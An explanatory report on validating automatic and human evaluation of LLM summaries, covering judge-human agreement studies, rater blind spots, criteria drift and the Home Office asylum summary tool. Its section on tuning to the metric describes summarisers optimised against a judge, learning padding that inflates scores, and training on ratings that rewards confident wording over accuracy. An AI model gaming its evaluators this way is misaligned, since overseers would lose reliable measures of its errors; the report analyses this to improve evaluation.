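The LLM judges did best on news, but their advantage disappeared on scientific papers. Their tau was 0 for coverage of important content in government reports. No metric was reliable everywhere, so a good result on SummEval is a poor basis for choosing a metric for long reports.

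The individual figures are much less certain than they look. The results for papers and reports appear to come from ranking only 12 summarisation systems. With 12 systems, a metric unrelated to human ratings would have a tau above 0.43 or below −0.43 about one time in 20. Some judges had a perfect tau of 1.0 on patents, but the values there are consistent with a ranking of only five systems. The judges were small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the study can't show that the best current models fail on long documents.

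Those documents may not have been very long either. *LLM-ReSum* gives the government reports an average length of 27,631 words, but it also gives a length of 105 words for one-sentence summaries from a news dataset. Both figures are probably character counts, which would make the reports about 4,500 words long. The company's 300-page reports would be far longer.

Metrics that need reference summaries also tend to match human ratings less well on newer systems. For *References Matter* (2025), three master's students rated summaries that four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, had written of 48 documents. Correlations between the ratings and metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore were weak or absent, and generally lower than for the older systems in SummEval. Extra reference summaries improved the correlations on SummEval but not on the LLM summaries.

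Some of this drop is unsurprising, because the four LLMs' average consistency ratings ranged only from 4.14 to 4.61 out of 5, which left little variation for a metric to track. Still, a company choosing between two good systems has to distinguish summaries within this narrow range. The newer models may also not be the only cause of the drop, since the documents covered 12 genres instead of only news. ROUGE remains popular despite these results, appearing in 79% of the recent summarisation papers that the same researchers surveyed.

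### Two studies in companies

Wu, Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb (2025) ran a study much like the hypothetical company's, described in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*. Airbnb uses an LLM to write notes on conversations between customers and support agents. A GPT-4o judge and human annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 522 cases: whether the notes covered the customer's issue, captured what the agent had promised to do, and were true to the conversation. The annotators' verdict was the majority answer from three passes. An expert auditor supplied the reference labels.

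The published precision and recall fit these counts:

| Criterion | Failed by the auditor | Caught by the judge | Judge's false alarms | Caught by annotators | Annotators' false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue | 27 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| Agent's promises | 12 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Truthfulness | 22 | 16 | 23 | 10 | 20 |

The judge had a higher F1 than the annotators on all three criteria and worked about 15 times as fast. Its accuracy was 94% to 97%, but it missed 27% to 42% of the failures, and most of the notes it flagged as untruthful were false alarms. The comparison is uncertain because there were few failures. For truthfulness, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 52% to 87% for the judge and 27% to 65% for the annotators.

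The result also depends on how independent the auditor was. Wu and colleagues' description of the comparison doesn't make clear whether the auditor saw the judge's verdicts before deciding. If so, the auditor's labels could have shifted towards those verdicts, as people's labels shifted towards a model's suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' study. With only one auditor, we also can't tell how many of the 61 failures another expert would have confirmed.

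The instructions may also have helped the judge. The annotators' guideline was to check whether the notes captured all the follow-up steps in the conversation. The judge's prompt was more precise. It limited these steps to actions that the agent promised to take afterwards, and it listed exceptions, such as promises that the agent kept before the conversation ended. If the auditor used this narrower definition, the annotators lost marks for following their own guideline. The prompt also had a flawed rule that, taken literally, passes any notes that mention no promise, even if the agent made one.

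The study gives reasonable evidence that GPT-4o could replace these annotators for this task, but much weaker evidence that it could replace an expert.

Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, did a much smaller check at the computer company Dell, where their GPT-4 judge scores a technical-support assistant's answers. Two experts gave yes/no verdicts on 60 answers. The judge agreed with the "majority human vote" on hallucination for 88% of the answers, on whether commands and error codes were intact for 91%, and on whether the advice was likely to solve the problem for 84%.

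Two experts can't form a majority when they disagree. The percentages don't fit 60 answers either, because 54 of 60 is 90% and 55 of 60 is 92%, so 91% is impossible. Chhabra and colleagues may have counted each expert's verdict separately, or they may have left out the answers on which the experts differed, which would have removed some of the hardest cases.

The judge's average score for intact commands and codes was between 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1. Errors of that kind were therefore probably rare, so 91% agreement is weak evidence that the judge catches them. The choice of judge affected the result in another part of the study, which compared two assistants on short queries. The difference between the assistants was significant with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge (p = 0.0005) but not with GPT-4 (p = 0.65).

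### Running the same judge again

LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so an LLM judge may pass a summary on one run and fail it on the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured this with three open models on SummaC's benchmark, which labels each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. They ran each judge three times with the same prompt and settings.

| Judge | Alpha between runs | Balanced accuracy, single run | Majority of three runs | Random choice switched off |
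|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If a judge failed half the summaries, its verdicts would differ between two runs on about a third of them at an alpha of 0.33, and on about a tenth at an alpha of 0.79.

Turning off random sampling makes a judge give the same answer each time, but it did not make any of these judges more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts performance, but the loss compared with a single ordinary run was under one point for every judge, which could be chance. There is clearer evidence that taking the majority of three runs helps slightly, by one to three points. Even with this majority vote, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy was only 80.6%, so most of its mistakes were ones it made repeatedly.

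The company should run its judge several times on the rated summaries and report how often the verdict changes. If it plans to use the majority verdict from three runs every month, it should validate that majority verdict rather than the verdict from a single run.

### How often researchers validate their judges

Yang and colleagues found that only 37% of text-generation papers using an LLM judge compared it with human ratings. Reports of human evaluation are often incomplete too. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite an earlier survey in which only 18% of 135 papers analyzed agreement between raters.

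Some of the papers without a comparison may rely on someone else's validation of the same model. That is risky because the result can change even with a new sample from the same study. DeepSeek V4 Pro's kappa fell by more than a third on such a sample.

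## What human ratings cannot settle

All the statistics so far treat the reference label as the truth, so they can't reveal an error that every rater overlooked, even with more ratings of the same kind.

### Errors that all the raters miss

Raters often miss the same errors, because errors that are hard for one person to find tend to be hard for others too. Suppose a table in a long report gives the share of late deliveries as 6%, and a footnote 40 pages later limits that figure to weekday orders. A summary that gives 6% for all orders is wrong, but a rater who finds the figure in the table will probably stop checking and miss the footnote.

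In the earlier example, two raters who each missed 20% of bad summaries both missed only 4%, because their mistakes were independent. Now suppose that ten in every 100 bad summaries contain an error like the one in the footnote, which neither rater ever finds, and that each rater misses ten of the other 90 at random:

| Per 100 bad summaries | Independent mistakes | Ten errors that neither rater can find |
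|---|---|---|
| Missed by each rater | 20 | 20 |
| Missed by both | 4 | 11 |
| Raters disagree | 32 | 18 |
| Total estimated from the overlap | 100 | 90 |

The ten hidden errors, which neither rater could find, make the labels worse but reduce disagreement between the raters, so kappa and alpha would both rise. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total number of errors by multiplying the numbers the two raters caught and dividing by the number both caught. The estimate accounts for errors the raters missed by chance, but not for the ten hidden ones.

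*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) indicates how many errors ordinary raters miss. Crowd workers checked the output of five LLMs, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for several types of error. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The crowd workers found that 5.0% of ordinary outputs misrepresented the request, which for a summary includes the article, while the researchers found that 15.2% did.

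Voting probably explains part of the gap. Each output in the study's first experiment had four ratings and the most common answer counted, so an error that only one person noticed didn't count. Carelessness doesn't explain the gap well, because when the researchers paired some outputs in that experiment with an answer to a different request, the crowd rated the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time.

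The specialists in *DeepFact* missed at least about a quarter of the errors planted in their own fields, so expertise helps less than one might hope. The best remedy is to have someone who knows the reports well plant hard-to-spot errors, such as an ignored footnote. This shows how often raters miss the types of error that person thought of.

To look for other types, the expert can slowly recheck a random sample of the 170 summaries that both raters passed. If the expert rechecks 30 and finds nothing wrong, as many as 14 of the 170 could still be bad, at 95% confidence. That is a lot compared with the 20 summaries that are bad according to the reference labels.

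### Confident wording and prior expectations

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects what raters notice. They instructed the LLMs to respond either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid this instruction from the crowd workers. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Misrepresents the request: crowd | Misrepresents the request: researchers | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers |
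|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the wording became more confident, the crowd marked fewer errors and the researchers marked more. The researchers' increase could be chance because, judging by their percentages, they rated only 48 to 59 outputs per row. They also admit that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The drop in errors marked by the crowd is less likely to be chance, since the crowd rated several times as many outputs. The models date from 2023, but there is no obvious reason readers would now be harder to persuade with a confident tone.

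A poor impression on one criterion can also lower a rater's scores on others. The crowd rated the misplaced answers as less factual, although a statement's truth doesn't depend on the request. The company's raters could similarly fail an off-topic summary for hallucination even when the source supports every word.

The hallucination guideline should reduce both effects, because raters must find supporting lines for every claim and fail wording stronger than the source. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, examples and trained raters to help only partly, but they didn't test a guideline like this.

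Beliefs about a system can affect ratings before a rater sees any of its output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks with one of six LLMs. Each person first saw a web page describing either the model they would use, a better one or a worse one. Before starting, people who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of their work, as scored by a GPT-5 judge, depended on the actual model, not the description. Changes in people's impressions had no significant relationship with that quality, but did depend on whether the model had met their expectations.

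These participants rated how useful and intelligent a model seemed. They didn't check its statements against a source, so the study can't show how much expectations would affect the company's raters, who don't know which version wrote a summary. The study gives a stronger reason for caution about user surveys. If the company announces that its system has passed a validation study and then asks employees whether they trust the summaries, their answers will partly reflect the announcement.

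### Criteria that change during rating

Raters may also change their minds about what makes an output bad. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nine practitioners who used EvalGen to evaluate an LLM that extracted names from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes an automatic check for each one, and compares the checks with the user's own good/bad verdicts.

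Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them started by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. One of the two also failed some outputs only to be consistent with earlier verdicts. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that people cannot settle criteria completely before judging some outputs.

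This is a problem for a team with a written guideline. If the team keeps the guideline fixed, raters may have to apply a rule they now think is wrong. If it changes the rule halfway, "fail" means different things in the first 100 summaries and the next 100, and no metric can match both. Drift can also lower the standard to fit what the system produces. Moving from "all" to "most" is the same leniency that Zhang and colleagues suspected in raters who pass mostly correct summaries. After seeing "Leeds, West Yorkshire" a dozen times, the company's raters may stop failing it.

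The evidence of drift comes from nine people who were inventing criteria in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes, not applying a piloted guideline. A pilot should therefore reveal much of the drift before the main study. During the main study, the company can keep the rules fixed and have raters write down any changes they want. Afterwards, it can apply the revised rules to a sample of the summaries and count how many verdicts change. It should also shuffle the summaries, because if raters judge the old version of the system one week and the new version the next, growing leniency will look like an improvement.

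### How much of this is subjective

Not all ratings of summaries are matters of opinion, and the criteria called "subjective" differ greatly. When two raters disagree about whether the source supports a claim, one of them can often settle it by pointing to a line in the source. The gap between Hosking and colleagues' crowd and the researchers is probably mostly of this kind, because careful checking takes time. The specialists in *DeepFact* also became much more accurate once they could weigh a model's evidence.

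A source text cannot show which of its findings are most important, because that depends on what the reader needs. Two employees who ask for the main reasons for a delay may need different reasons, and both can be right about which ones matter. SummEval's experts agreed much more closely on consistency with the source than on relevance.

Morabito and colleagues' results are consistent with this. How the model was described significantly affected whether it met people's expectations in only one task, inventing funny acronyms, which had no right answer. But that task always came last, so the order could also explain the result.

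Rating a summary's faithfulness involves some choices that evidence can't settle, such as how to treat a sentence that has two reasonable readings or one that adds true background from outside the source. A team can show that its raters follow a rule for such cases consistently, but ratings made under the rule can't show that the rule is right.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses an LLM to summarise interviews with people who claim asylum. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the caseworkers who decide the claims use the summaries to familiarise themselves with each case. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which technical specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the caseworkers who used the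 remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them.

The first figure shows that roughly one summary in 11 failed a specialist's check, which is a good reason not to use the tool without human review. It doesn't separate inaccurate summaries from incomplete ones or measure severity. A wrong date of arrival and a missing account of torture would each count as one failure. In medicine, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) treats safety as something to assess alongside the hallucination rate. The Home Office evaluation also doesn't report whether two specialists ever checked the same summary so, as with the single auditor at Airbnb, readers can't tell how many of the failures a second expert would have confirmed.

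The 23% instead measures confidence, an impression of the kind that Morabito and colleagues studied. The survey had 26 respondents, so the figure is consistent with six people. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. If both figures are right, some people received wrong information and still felt confident.

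**Effect on decisions.** The Home Office spot-checked decisions made with and without the tool, found that similar proportions were sound, and concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality. The evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions checked, but caseworkers logged only 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Even if every logged case were checked, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, assuming 90% of decisions in each group were sound.

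A more basic limitation of the pilot was that it could not show what happens when a caseworker relies on a bad summary, because the specialists had already removed the ones they considered bad. In interviews, caseworkers said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people don't always notice such influence.

A direct test would use closed cases. Every caseworker would receive the full transcript and, at random, either an accurate summary or one with a planted error. The Home Office could then compare their decisions and count how many caseworkers noticed the error.

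In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to an MP's question about error rates, the minister Alex Norris gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. The tool went into operation a week later. Norris told Parliament at the time that the Home Office was still setting out its approach to ongoing evaluation, and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim.

Later figures come from a six-month investigation by the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, subject experts at the Home Office checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed. A second review covered 56 summaries, and 30 failed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives the first-round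 counts as 139 passes and 45 fails, which leaves 19 of the 203 unexplained.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* concludes that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. That may be true, but the percentages alone can't show whether the summaries got worse, because the two reviews used different pass criteria. The pilot removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. Under the later rule, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if its consistency score is 2 or below or if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid". Reviewers also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on that doesn't fail it. The later rule is therefore more lenient about omissions, but it adds a ground for failure that the pilot doesn't mention.

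The second review is the only public evidence on how much the reviewers agree. If it used the same rule, it overturned at least 15 of the 45 original fails. Illingworth reports that only summaries that had failed or been flagged went to this review, so it would have missed errors in the remaining passes.

The Open Rights Group also objects that the Home Office checked only about 0.3% of summaries. This share is an estimate, since the Home Office hasn't disclosed the total, and it matters less than how the Home Office chose the 203 summaries it checked and how few of them concern any one group. A random sample of 203 would put the fail rate between about 17% and 28% whether it came from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. In an earlier briefing, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), the organisation pointed out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the pilot's errors were spread across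 nationalities, languages and complex cases. If a language accounts for 5% of interviews, a random sample of 203 would include only about ten interviews in that language.

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps because the information regulator has ruled that the Home Office may withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The most useful additions to them would be the marking rules, the severity of each fail, and separate verdicts from two reviewers on the same summaries.

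### Tuning to the metric

Even an excellent validation study describes one metric on one kind of summary at one time. Godbole and Jia's results show that error rates measured on one summariser can be a poor guide to error rates on another, and new subjects or queries can cause the same problem. A judge that the company tested on questions about single figures may be less accurate when employees start asking for comparisons between reports.

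Using the metric also changes the summaries it judges. Suppose the company rewrites any summary that its judge fails until the judge passes it. With the error rates from the earlier example, about 3.6% of the summaries that employees see will still be bad. If the company runs the same judge on the summaries employees see, and the judge repeats its verdicts, it will pass all of them, including the bad ones. Its sensitivity on those summaries is therefore zero.

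The effect is less extreme but harder to notice when developers adjust the summariser to raise its scores. In this invented example, they remove most of the errors the judge detects, none of the errors it misses, and some harmless phrases it used to flag.

| Per 1,000 summaries | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Bad summaries | 100 | 40 |
| Bad summaries that the judge fails | 70 | 10 |
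| Sound summaries that the judge fails | 90 | 48 |
| Judge's fail rate | 16% | 5.8% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 25% |
| Fail rate corrected with the old error rates | 10% | 0% (the formula gives −7%) |

The summariser's share of bad summaries has fallen from 10% to 4%, but the corrected figure suggests that it has fallen to zero. A real summariser could also learn to add padding if it were tuned on the metrics whose scores Ramprasad and Wallace inflated with empty phrases.

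Human ratings have the same weakness when they are used as a training target. In Hosking and colleagues' study, more assertive outputs got higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which its developers had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. The researchers call this preliminary evidence, and Llama 2 differed from the other models in other ways. But if raters overlook errors in confident text, training on their ratings could make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

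### When to validate again

The company doesn't need to repeat the whole study after every change. It depends on whether the existing labels still apply:

| What changes | Are the old labels still usable? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or cut-off | Yes, because the summaries are the same | Run the new judge on the summaries that people have already rated, leaving out any that the developers used for tuning |
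| The summariser, the reports or the queries | Only for the old conditions | Have people rate a new random sample |
| The guideline | Not where the new rule could change the verdict | Rerate those summaries and give the judge the new rule |

Some changes happen without anyone at the company choosing them. The Open Rights Group notes in its briefing that Microsoft's cloud service regularly replaces versions of the models it hosts, which could change the Home Office's summaries even if its prompt stays the same. Employees' questions also shift over time. The company could have people rate 20 randomly chosen summaries every month, including ones that the judge failed. One month's ratings would reveal only a drastic change. A year's ratings would include about 24 bad summaries at a fail rate of 10%, slightly more than the original study had.
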